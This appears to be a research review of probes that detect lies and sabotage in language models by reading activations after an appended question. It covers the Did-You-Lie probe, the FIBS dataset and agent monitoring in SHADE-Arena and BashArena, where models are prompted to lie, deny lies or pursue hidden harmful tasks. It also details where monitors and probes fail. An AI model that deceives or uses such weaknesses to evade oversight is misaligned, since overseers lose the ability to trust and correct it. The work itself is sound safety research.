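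Questions from a single category were enough for good results, and even nonsense questions worked, which counts against the idea that the question has to be about the lie. However, a relevant question seems to be far more efficient. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method with 50 unrelated questions, the median balanced accuracy was 0.81, about the same as they got by reading activations after a single question about lying. Reading activations at the answers to the 50 unrelated questions lowered the median to 0.76.

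Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read activations instead of answers. They trained their strategic-deception probes on factual statements that followed instructions to be honest or to deceive, with no follow-up question. They scored a reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. They also tested the trained probe on follow-up questions, which makes their work a direct forerunner of the methods below.

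Their best-known result, on a role-playing test, fell from at least 96% of lies caught to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues stopped pooling token scores to set the threshold. Pooling can set the threshold too low, which catches more lies but also flags more honest answers than intended. Suppose 98 honest answers have 100 low-scoring tokens each, and two honest answers have a single high-scoring token. The two high scores make up only 0.02% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can lie below both. It then flags two of the 100 honest answers, twice the intended rate.

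The correction doesn't change how the texts are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold was unstable and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

### What the sleeper-agent probe adds

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe offers no evidence for appending a question when reading a model's internals, because Anthropic used the question only to build the probe. The experiments do provide some evidence about which questions make a good probe. Several questions about helpfulness or danger gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. Questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7% when they had an obvious answer, so that one of the two replies was plainly false. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally did much worse. On Claude 2 without the sleeper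 training, the method correctly found no difference between the requests.

A direction built from a plain falsehood could pick out requests that would trigger sabotage. This gives some support to training a probe on yes/no answers, because it suggests that a false answer and planned misbehaviour have something in common inside these models. The support is limited because the difference between harmless and triggering requests was also the main axis of variation among coding requests in the middle layers, so many directions would have found it.

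### The Did-You-Lie probe

Cooney and colleagues appended the question both when training their Did-You-Lie probe and when using it. To collect training data, they asked a model which country a famous city is in. One system prompt told the model to answer honestly, another told it to lie but admit the lie when asked, and a third told it to lie and then deny having lied. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that wrong answers would not be due to ignorance. They then asked whether the model had lied in its last message, and discarded any honest conversation in which it falsely confessed.

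| Instruction | First answer | Reply to "Did you lie?" |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | True | No |
| Lie, then confess | False | Yes |
| Lie, then double down | False | No |

Every "Yes" in this data comes from a liar, so the probe can identify the confessions from the word alone. A "No" can come from an honest model or a liar, so the probe needs other information in the activation to tell them apart. Without the conversations in which the model doubles down on its lie, the probe might have learned only to read the answer.

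The probe reads one layer at the yes/no token. A reasoning model may produce reasoning tokens before it replies, but the probe does not read them. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers to everyday requests, with the same follow-up question attached. They used a separate set of prompted lies to choose the layer and the type of classifier.

The main test, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lies through direct orders, pressure or role-play. Half of the lying prompts tell the model to maintain the lie when challenged, which makes the test harder for a method that relies on a challenge. Some answers may be wrongly labelled as lies, because a model playing a role might sincerely adopt its character's beliefs.

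Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, with a median of about 0.82. It was generally higher on more capable models, but there were many exceptions. The probe did best on Qwen3.5 27B and GLM-4.7, at 0.93, but scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. Balanced accuracy depends on where the threshold is set, so badly placed thresholds may account for some of the low scores.

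The probe was trained on cities but also works on other trivia and other reasons for lying. However, its median is no better than the 0.84 from a strategic-deception probe that reads the lie itself. Asking another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to judge the transcript often worked better still. When it could read the subject model's written reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on several of the strongest models. The Did-You-Lie probe is most useful on models that write no reasoning. On four older models of this kind, it scored between 0.70 and 0.78, while GPT-5.5 Pro was close to guessing, between 0.52 and 0.60.

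A smaller experiment gives better support for asking a follow-up question. Cooney and colleagues told Qwen3.5 27B that the user was a woman or, in another version, a man, and instructed it to use this knowledge but deny having it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93, while the strategic-deception probe performed at chance. Denying a secret about the user is quite different from giving the wrong country for a city, so a question about lying may help a probe detect lies that look unfamiliar when the model tells them. However, the experiment covered only one model and one kind of secret, and the probe did much worse when the researchers trained the secret into the model.

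### A dataset built from second answers

The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on a single type of question under instructions to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted a much broader set of examples, which follow-up questions made easy to produce. Their FIBS dataset (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including medical exam questions, sales conversations, social deception games and reports on the output of software tools.

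They label a transcript as false if the final answer contradicts something the transcript establishes or a fact any competent model would have learned. The label doesn't depend on which model processes the text, so they can reuse the data with every subject model. In 19 of the 28 families, the final answer is the reply to an added follow-up question. The Sydney example gives four combinations.

| First reply | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Type | Label |
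|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Honest, then honest | Honest |
| Canberra | No | Honest, then deceptive | False |
| Sydney | No | Deceptive, then honest | Honest |
| Sydney | Yes | Deceptive, then deceptive | False |

This differs from the Did-You-Lie data, where a confession still marks the model as a liar. Here a confession is an honest answer.

The design also makes shortcuts harder. "Yes" appears once with each label, and so does "Sydney", so neither predicts the label without the other. A linear probe cannot predict the label by adding two signals, one for a false first reply and one for the word "Yes", because no weighted sum of the two is high for exactly the second and fourth rows. The probe can succeed on these examples only if the model has already combined them and represented whether the second answer is true. On held-out transcripts, linear probes on the activations of Qwen3.5-397B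 had an average AUROC of 0.925.

Some families of real transcripts contain only two of the table's four combinations. Another model also wrote most of the deceptive answers under hidden instructions, so their style might distinguish them from honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this risk by using fixed text for a third of the second answers, so that identical words are true in one transcript and false in another. They also varied the questions. Another model wrote about half of them for the specific conversation, and many of these have nothing to do with honesty, such as whether a reply mentioned a particular word.

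A transcript was kept only if four inexpensive models all agreed with its label. An estimated 0.74% of the remaining labels are wrong, taking Claude Fable 5's judgements as correct. A more serious limitation is that almost none of the text comes from the models under study, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe on activations from the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The two simplest, a set of linear probes and a set of small neural networks, read the last token of the answer. The other two read all the tokens of the question and answer. Of these, the covariance probe summarises how the activations vary together across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

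### Scoring both answers

To monitor an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues calculate a contrast score after each of its steps. For the two simplest probes, it is

score = average over layers of [ σ(s(lie)) − σ(s(truth)) ]

where s is the probe's raw output for the copy with that answer and σ is the sigmoid. The "lie" is whichever answer would be false if the agent had misbehaved. For "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" it is "No."

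Suppose the agent has just sent money to a stranger. At one layer the probe gives 0.90 to "No." and 0.30 to "Yes.", and at another it gives 0.70 and 0.40. The differences are 0.60 and 0.30, so the contrast score is their average, 0.45. After an honest step, "Yes." would be a false confession, so the score should be negative.

Taking the difference removes only some of the effect of irrelevant features in the transcript when those features change the raw output. If the raw outputs are 2 and 0, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.50, a difference of 0.38. If an unusual topic adds 1 to both raw outputs, the sigmoid gives 0.95 and 0.73, a difference of 0.22. The difference is still positive, but a fixed threshold of 0.30 would now miss the step.

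### Results with agents

The test tasks come from SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated office and server-administration jobs in which the system prompt sometimes adds a hidden harmful task, such as leaking passwords. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a language model to judge at which step each agent first worked on the hidden task. They counted that step and all later ones as positive, and earlier steps and honest runs as negative. They compared the probes with language models that read the text of the transcript without the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

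On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. This gap is small, but it was wider at the low false-alarm rates that a working monitor needs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the covariance probe caught 73% of the positive steps, while Qwen monitoring its own transcript caught 30%. The best probe on each of the three largest agents also beat the self-report logit at this rate. The next table gives the results on BashArena, with each probe and monitor scoring the same steps. Each entry shows the share of positive steps caught at 1% false alarms, followed by the AUROC in brackets.

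| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring itself | Covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) | 73% (0.980) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% (0.967) | 0% (0.866) | 66% (0.972) |
| Kimi K3 | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) | 92% (0.991) |

Nemotron's self-monitoring caught nothing because it gave the maximum suspicion score to slightly more than 1% of the innocent steps, so no threshold could meet the target.

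These are the best results so far for reading activations after a follow-up question, and they come from the agents' own long runs, which are quite different from the training data. Adding training data kept improving the probes, up to the full dataset. The agent's size also mattered, and on Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest, no probe caught more than 14% of the positive steps in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false alarm rate.

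The comparison with text monitors is less one-sided than it looks. No single type of probe was best on every agent. On Nemotron-3 Ultra in SHADE-Arena, the linear probes caught 46% of the positive steps and the covariance probe only 29%, so choosing the best probe after the fact makes the method look better than it is. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1%, compared with 64.5% for the best probe. Some commercial monitors also refused to process suspicious steps, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm, which made low false-alarm rates impossible for some of the monitors. The agent's hidden task was in its system prompt, which the text monitors did not receive.

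The thresholds are also optimistic, because the researchers set them using the test's own innocent steps. Even a monitor with a true false positive rate of 1% per step would raise roughly 0.8 false alarms per honest run by Qwen3.5-397B on BashArena, since those runs averaged about 78 steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could be a problem in practice.

### How much the wording matters

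If the question only gives the probe a convenient place to read, its exact wording should make little difference. Cooney and colleagues tested this by training separate probes for three different questions. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy on Varied Deception.

| Topic of the question | Median across models | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model lied | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
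| Whether it was being honest | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Whether its answer was truthful | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

They describe the differences between models as small and inconsistent. "Inconsistent" is fair, but a change of 0.14 on DeepSeek-V3.2 is not small. Each wording had its own trained probe and threshold, so some of the variation may come from those rather than from the question.

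Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the probe fixed, changing only the question at reading time, and reporting AUROC. Their three questions asked whether the agent had acted against the user's intent, done anything the user did not ask for, or worked towards a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

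The number of parameters does not fully explain this. On Nemotron-3 Super, which has 120 billion, the AUROC still varied by up to 0.12. The type of probe also mattered. On Kimi K3 in BashArena, the covariance and axial probes stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 with every question, while the two simpler types ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Probes that use the whole question and answer may therefore be less sensitive to wording than those that use only the last token.

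The question about a hidden side task, which describes exactly what the tests contain, worked best in 40 of the 48 combinations of agent, probe and test. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the more general question about unrequested actions for their main SHADE-Arena results, but used the side-task question for BashArena, where it raised the AUROC of most probes by 0.03 to 0.12. Someone monitoring a real agent would not know in advance what form the misconduct would take, so the SHADE-Arena results are the better guide to how a general question performs.

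### The cost of a reading

To take a reading, the researcher adds a short question and a one-word answer to a copy of the conversation. The contrast score needs two copies, but the researcher supplies both answers, so the model generates nothing. A text monitor uses a separate model to read the whole transcript and write an assessment. Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed Claude Haiku 5.5 up to 8,192 tokens per step for this. On reasoning models, the Did-You-Lie probe takes more compute than a contrast score because the models may think before they answer.

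The standard chat formats of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives. Adding a follow-up question therefore changes the text before it, and the server can reuse its stored computation only up to the first deletion. It has to process the remaining visible text again, although it could store this second computation and extend it as the run continues. Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning, so a reading requires processing only the added tokens.

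Keeping the reasoning on the other models would avoid the extra work, but it can make the reading worse. On SHADE-Arena, it lowered the AUROC of every probe on Nemotron-3 Nano by 0.13 to 0.17, but changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 on the much larger Nemotron-3 Ultra.

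## The view that an appended question makes the model compute something new

On this view, an appended question may cause the model to compute that its earlier answer was false. A probe that detects a lie from the activations at the question shows that this information is present there, but the model may not have represented it when it gave the answer.

### The argument from causal order

The activations at the added words do not exist until the researcher adds those words. If H stands for all the earlier activations, q for the added words and θ for the model's weights, the activation that the probe reads is

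s = g(H, q, θ)

where g stands for everything the layers do at the added tokens. The same layers retrieve facts, compare statements and do arithmetic in the rest of the text, so they can do so here too. The sign of a lie in s might come from H, because the model had already represented the answer as false. It might also come from g, because the model retrieved the right answer and made the comparison at the added tokens. The probe's output can be the same in both cases. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can work out the answer when asked, not that it had done so.

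Suppose a text mentions that a school bought 48 chairs and, three sentences later, 37 desks. Nothing in the text requires the sum. If a researcher appends "How many pieces of furniture did the school buy?", a probe may well read 85 at the end of the question, but few people would conclude that the model had computed 85 while processing the sentence about desks. Similarly, an agent that sends money to a stranger needs an account number and an amount to write the command, but not a judgement about whether the user asked for the payment.

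The argument's weak point is the step from "not required" to "not computed". Later tokens attend to earlier ones, so training rewards a model for preparing results that later tokens often need. A model told to lie about Australia's capital also has a use for "Canberra" before it writes "Sydney", because it has to avoid the right answer. This makes the argument less convincing for prompted lies than for the furniture example. The argument removes one reason to believe that the model knew earlier, but it doesn't show that the model did not know.

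### Usable information

Defenders of the other view can reply that the question adds no information about the case. The added words and the weights are the same for every transcript, so s varies between transcripts only because H does. Let Y be whether the transcript contains a lie. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

I(s; Y) ≤ I(H; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anything a probe can learn about the lie from s was already in H, and the added tokens only make it easier to extract. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, makes the same point about processed data in general, which "can only make existing information more usable".

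The reply is correct but proves less than it seems to. The model computes H from the text, so by the same theorem the text contains at least as much information about the lie as H does. By this measure, the sentences about furniture already contained the number 85 before any model processed them.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that depends on who is trying to extract it. Their example is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain the opponent's plans in the ordinary sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are almost useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher, and decrypting them makes the plans usable.

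To calculate usable information, the researcher first chooses a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the average error of the best predictor in V that sees X, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same for the best predictor that sees nothing. Processing X can increase the difference H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X) when V is restricted, but cannot when V contains every possible predictor, because the difference is then ordinary mutual information.

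The FIBS data has four combinations of first reply and second answer. Let a be +1 if the first reply is true and −1 if it is false, and let b be +1 if the second answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The second answer is honest exactly when a and b are equal. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and the activation holds a and b along two separate directions. The mutual information between the activation and the honesty label is then 1 bit, but the best linear probe gives every case a probability of 0.5. Its error is 1 bit, the same as without the activation, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer computes the product a × b, a linear probe can read the label directly. Its error falls towards zero and the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

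"Easier to extract" can therefore describe copying a finished judgement from one token to another, multiplying two signals, or breaking a cipher. The phrase does not specify how much work the model did at the added tokens, which is where the two views differ.

The model's architecture limits the new computation that an appended question can prompt. Each added token passes through the layers once, so more tokens allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent steps. This limit disappears if the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Some reasoning models do this before the yes/no token that the Did-You-Lie probe reads, so the probe may be reading the result of extensive new reasoning.

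### What added tokens can do

To test whether models compute at added tokens, researchers have added tokens with no content. Goyal and colleagues introduced pause tokens, which give a model extra positions at which to compute before it answers. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) credits them with showing that these tokens can improve reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks recount in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that pause tokens helped on various benchmarks when they were present from pretraining onwards, but gave mixed results when researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning.

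*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with plain filler, such as a row of dots, than when they answered directly. Small models could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. However, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) cites theoretical work by London and Kanade showing that pause tokens strictly increase what a model with a fixed number of layers can compute.

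Newer models benefit from extra tokens without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to gain more. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer maths problems without written reasoning. Inserting the numbers 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems from 45% to 51%, and 300 words of meaningless placeholder text worked equally well. The table shows accuracy on generated arithmetic problems.

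| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

The effect is not universal, and filler badly hurt Gemini 3 Pro. Repeating the problem was more reliable, perhaps because the model processes the second copy with the whole problem already in context. The tokens of an appended question can likewise attend to the complete transcript.

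Accuracy alone does not show what a model computes at the filler. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, then converted the activations at each dot into the model's vocabulary to see which numbers ranked highest. The first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly, but was missing when it answered wrongly, even though the two numbers were still there.

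They also checked whether the model used these numbers. In a simpler task that adds one retrieved fact to a given number, they copied the stored computation at the dots from one problem into another. The answer to the first problem rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. Filler placed before the question did not help.

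This is close to the furniture example. The model used the added tokens to retrieve facts and combine them into something that was not in the text. On the harder task of solving a chain of equations, adding 25 or more dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to as much as 61%.

Some of the gain from filler may not come from extra work on the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three tasks and found gains of up to 13 points, which depended on the model, the task and the type of filler. On one multiplication test, the gain remained even when they prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, so the model could not have been using the filler to work on the problem in that case. Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. Lists of words such as animal names cut the multiplication accuracy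 of Qwen3.5-397B from about 91% to almost zero, and the model often stopped following the required answer format.

These experiments also differ from lie detection in that the model had read the problem before it reached the filler, whereas a follow-up question has to introduce its own subject, usually in about a dozen tokens. But the task in lie detection is often easier. Noticing that Sydney is not the capital of Australia takes one familiar fact and a comparison, while DeepSeek V3 could sometimes add two atomic numbers with no filler. A short question therefore quite plausibly gives the model enough tokens to check the statement.

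### Prompts that teach and probes that learn

Anyone who holds the computation view also has to consider where the answer comes from, since the question or the probe's training might supply part of it.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied prompts for extracting facts from BERT, an early language model. They used training examples to optimise a sequence of vectors that replaces the words of a handwritten prompt such as "Dante was born in". This raised accuracy from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. A natural interpretation is that the better prompts retrieved more of the facts stored in BERT.

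However, many of the facts were predictable from the training examples. A simple classifier without a language model got 24.6% of them right by learning patterns, for instance that the maker of the Chevrolet Impala is probably Chevrolet. Zhong and colleagues then optimised prompts for a network with random weights, which had learned no facts. The network still gave a fair number of correct answers because the optimised prompts supplied them.

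A fixed, handwritten question such as "Did you lie?" cannot teach a model this much, because nobody has tuned it on thousands of answers. But a handwritten question can still supply a standard. For example, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" prompts the model to compare its actions with the user's request, which it may never have done otherwise. The question about a hidden side task also describes the kind of misconduct to look for.

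The probe is a more obvious place for new learning, since researchers train it on labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by training probes to identify parts of speech from a model's activations, then training the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a random label. The model cannot have represented these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

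A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network had 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have learned almost any labelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the usual conclusion that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has found the intended property.

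Researchers can adapt the control to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels among activations at the same position. Average AUROC was higher for the real probes than for these controls, by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for lie probes could shuffle labels among conversations on the same topic.

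Probing is harder to interpret when the probe is a prompt, because the language model itself does the learning and the boundary between what the model represents and what the probe learns is unclear. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt in place of a separate classifier and reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. By the usual standard, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

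Even a perfectly selective probe would not settle the dispute about appended questions, because selectivity concerns what the probe has learned, not what the subject model computes before the probe reads its activations. If the model adds 48 and 37 at the end of the question, the activations there represent 85, and a selective probe will find it.

A better control would be a question about something the model had no reason to work out earlier. The FIBS questions about whether a reply mentioned a particular word would work, but the average AUROC on held-out transcripts combines them with questions about lying. If probes do equally well on both kinds, their success on lies is weak evidence that the model had worked out the answer before the question was appended.

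### How asking about truth changes truth directions

Two studies found that the direction along which activations separate true from false statements changes considerably when a question is appended. If the question only made an existing judgement easier to read, one might expect that direction to stay much the same.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without an appended question, the layer at which probes could first read truth depended on the task. For simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. For arithmetic and for counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, probes could read truth only in much later layers. But in layers 4 to 10, the city probes almost always ranked false negated statements above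 true ones.

They then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The question made a readable truth direction appear later on some tasks and lowered its best performance on others. It also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it. For sums with two operations, transfer was weak without the question, but AUROC reached 0.96 with it.

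A question placed before the statement, unlike an appended one, can change the activations of the statement itself. But a control experiment suggests that much of the change happens after the statement, at the cue "Answer:", where the model is to give its judgement. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed this cue, the truth directions stayed close to those found with no question. The cue alone did not produce the whole effect, because an instruction to read the sentence, followed by the same cue, did not change transfer between tasks in the way that a question about truth did.

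In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) added the question "Is the above statement correct?" after each statement. They compared the truth directions for six topics in Llama 2 7B with and without the question. Adding it raised the cosine similarity between directions for different topics from 0.25–0.70 to 0.73–0.85, where 1 means identical. Probes trained on one topic also worked better on the others.

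The computation view explains this well, because a model that has to answer the same question about animals, cities and inventions will probably represent its verdict in a similar way each time. But the rival view can also explain it, if the model already had a verdict for each statement and converted it to a common form when asked. The results show that the model does substantial processing at the question, but they don't show whether it had already reached a verdict.

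### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active in someone's mind now, from dispositional beliefs, which are available when needed. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is in France. Some philosophers also distinguish stored beliefs from a mere readiness to form new ones. For example, most people would agree that 48 chairs and 37 desks make 85 pieces of furniture, but they have probably never considered it before being asked.

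A successful reading after an appended question shows at most that the model has a dispositional belief or a readiness to form one. Even this can depend on how the question is worded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it in any suitable context, but as known only if the model can recall it however the question is phrased. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found similar fragility in the activations in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos to statements, translated them or rearranged their words, then trained new probes on the results. True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar, even for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Asking the model whether a statement was true did not solve the problem, and on simple statements this method deteriorated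 faster than the probes.

To judge whether a model was deceiving somebody when it answered, we need evidence of an occurrent belief, or at least that the belief influenced the answer. Suppose one model writes "Sydney" because its instructions tell it to mislead the user, and another writes it by repeating a common mistake. Both may recognise the error when asked. Cooney and colleagues checked that the model could answer each question under a neutral prompt, but this check alone cannot show that the model used the right answer while writing the wrong one.

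A monitor that only has to stop harmful actions does not need to establish what the model had computed before the question. If an agent is about to send money to a stranger, it is enough that the model can recognise the payment as unauthorised when asked. The contrast scores of Hollinsworth and colleagues are therefore useful for this purpose whichever view is right.

The distinction also matters after the monitor raises an alarm. A careless agent and a saboteur may produce the same reading but call for different responses, since the careless agent's work needs better checking, while the saboteur may be hiding its aims. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence from activations that the model computed before the question was appended.

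## Whether the information is readable before the question is asked

If a model already represents "Sydney" as false when it writes the word, a good enough probe should detect this at "Sydney" or just after it, with no question in the text. If the model checks the statement only when asked, the probe should fail until the question appears. Comparing probe readings with and without the appended question is therefore the most direct test of the two views.

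If a probe detects lies before any question is asked, that is fairly good evidence that the model had already computed something correlated with lying. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have read the wrong token, had too little training data, or been too simple for the way the model stores the information. We need to rule out these explanations before counting a failure as evidence for the computation view.

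### The closing phrase and its control

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens came closest to a matched comparison, because the probes they tested on texts with a closing phrase had also been trained on texts with that phrase. They put 5,202 true and false statements on six topics (for example, "Paris is in Italy") into three kinds of short conversation, with and without small talk afterwards. They wrote all the conversations in advance, so the models were processing falsehoods already in the assistant's turn rather than generating them.

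Each probe read the last token of the conversation and was tested on a topic left out of its training data. Probes trained on bare statements worked well on short conversations but failed on long ones, as did probes trained on short conversations. Plots of the activations show that the long conversations formed clouds of quite different shape and size from the short ones, so the line that separated true from false in one cloud was in the wrong place for the other. When both versions ended with the phrase about lies, the clouds looked much more alike and the same line worked for both.

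The researchers proposed that small talk draws the model's attention away from the lie and the phrase about lies brings it back. The phrase asking the model to count letters tests this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy on the long conversations is 60% with no phrase, 75% with the letter-counting phrase and 90% with the phrase about lies. The first 15 points cannot come from asking about truth, because the letter-counting phrase doesn't ask about it. They come from giving every conversation the same ending, which gives the probe a standard place to read. The other 15 points come from what the phrase is about. In the actual experiment, accuracy rose at both steps in both models.

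The size of the second step is hard to interpret because counting letters could affect the comparison in either direction. It gives the model another task, which might leave less information about truth in the final activation and make the phrase about lies look better by comparison. It also requires the model to attend to the whole conversation, including the lie, which might have the opposite effect.

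With causal attention, the small talk cannot change the activations at the statement, because it comes later. Each long conversation begins with the corresponding short one, word for word, so a probe that works at the end of the short conversation would give exactly the same score at the same token of the long one. The information was therefore readable all along at that earlier token, though the researchers did not draw this conclusion. The probe failed because it read the activations at the end of the small talk, where the truth of an earlier remark was of little use to the model.

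This supports the view that the suffix brings out existing information, at least for simple facts in two 8-billion-parameter models. It does not show that the models used this information at the closing phrase. They could have represented the statement as false while first processing it, then evaluated it again at the phrase without using the earlier result.

The result also applies only to the probe's direction. The researchers subtracted the average activation for each topic and format before training and testing, which a monitor could not do with only one conversation.

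### How much a better place to read contributes

Reading at the end marker of an ordinary chat turn is standard and involves no request. von Klinski and colleagues measured the effect of reading there on Llama 3.3 70B, using answers the model gave as itself and as characters with false beliefs. They started with a probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, and changed one thing at a time. The table gives the AUROC for separating true answers from false ones. In the last column, both kinds of answer follow the same character's system prompt, so the probe cannot separate them by differences in the prompt.

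| Probe | Answers under their original prompts | All answers under the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Reads the end marker | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| Also trained in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Also trained on questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Moving the probe to the end marker produced by far the largest gain. A researcher who compared the last word with an appended question, without also testing the marker, could easily have credited the question with an improvement that any fixed token would have brought. On three further tests designed to expose shortcuts, however, the move lowered the AUROC on two and raised it slightly on the third, where the probe still ranked most answers in the wrong order.

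The marker follows every reply, honest or not, and doesn't prompt the model to check what it said. A strong reading there is therefore good evidence that the model represents the falsehood without being asked about it, although the marker is an extra token and the model could in principle do some new checking there.

Some probes average over the whole reply instead of choosing a token, which can dilute a signal that appears in only a few places. If four tokens in a 100-token reply have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the average over the reply is 0.04. The average over the last four tokens is 1 if those are the four with the signal, and 0 if none of them are. Averaging over the reply also makes the result depend on the reply's length and layout.

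The choice of tokens can even reverse the apparent effect of a change to the text. In one example, probes trained on role-play were tested on exam answers that a model got wrong on purpose. In a small Llama model, rewriting every answer as the same short sentence raised the AUROC when the probe averaged over the full reply, but lowered it for a probe trained to average over the last four tokens. Probes that read the lie itself often average over tokens, while probes that read after a question often use one token, so comparing the two can confuse the effect of the question with the effect of averaging.

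### Probes that work without a question

Several probes do well with nothing appended. On the answers in the middle column above, the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to read the end marker scored 0.980 on Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.901 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The Did-You-Lie probe scored higher on two Gemma models, with 0.962 against 0.945 on Gemma 3 27B and 1.000 against 0.964 on Gemma 4 31B. These scores cannot establish which place is better to read from, because the probes learned from different data and the system prompt reveals the label in this test. They are still good evidence that a probe can find information without an appended question.

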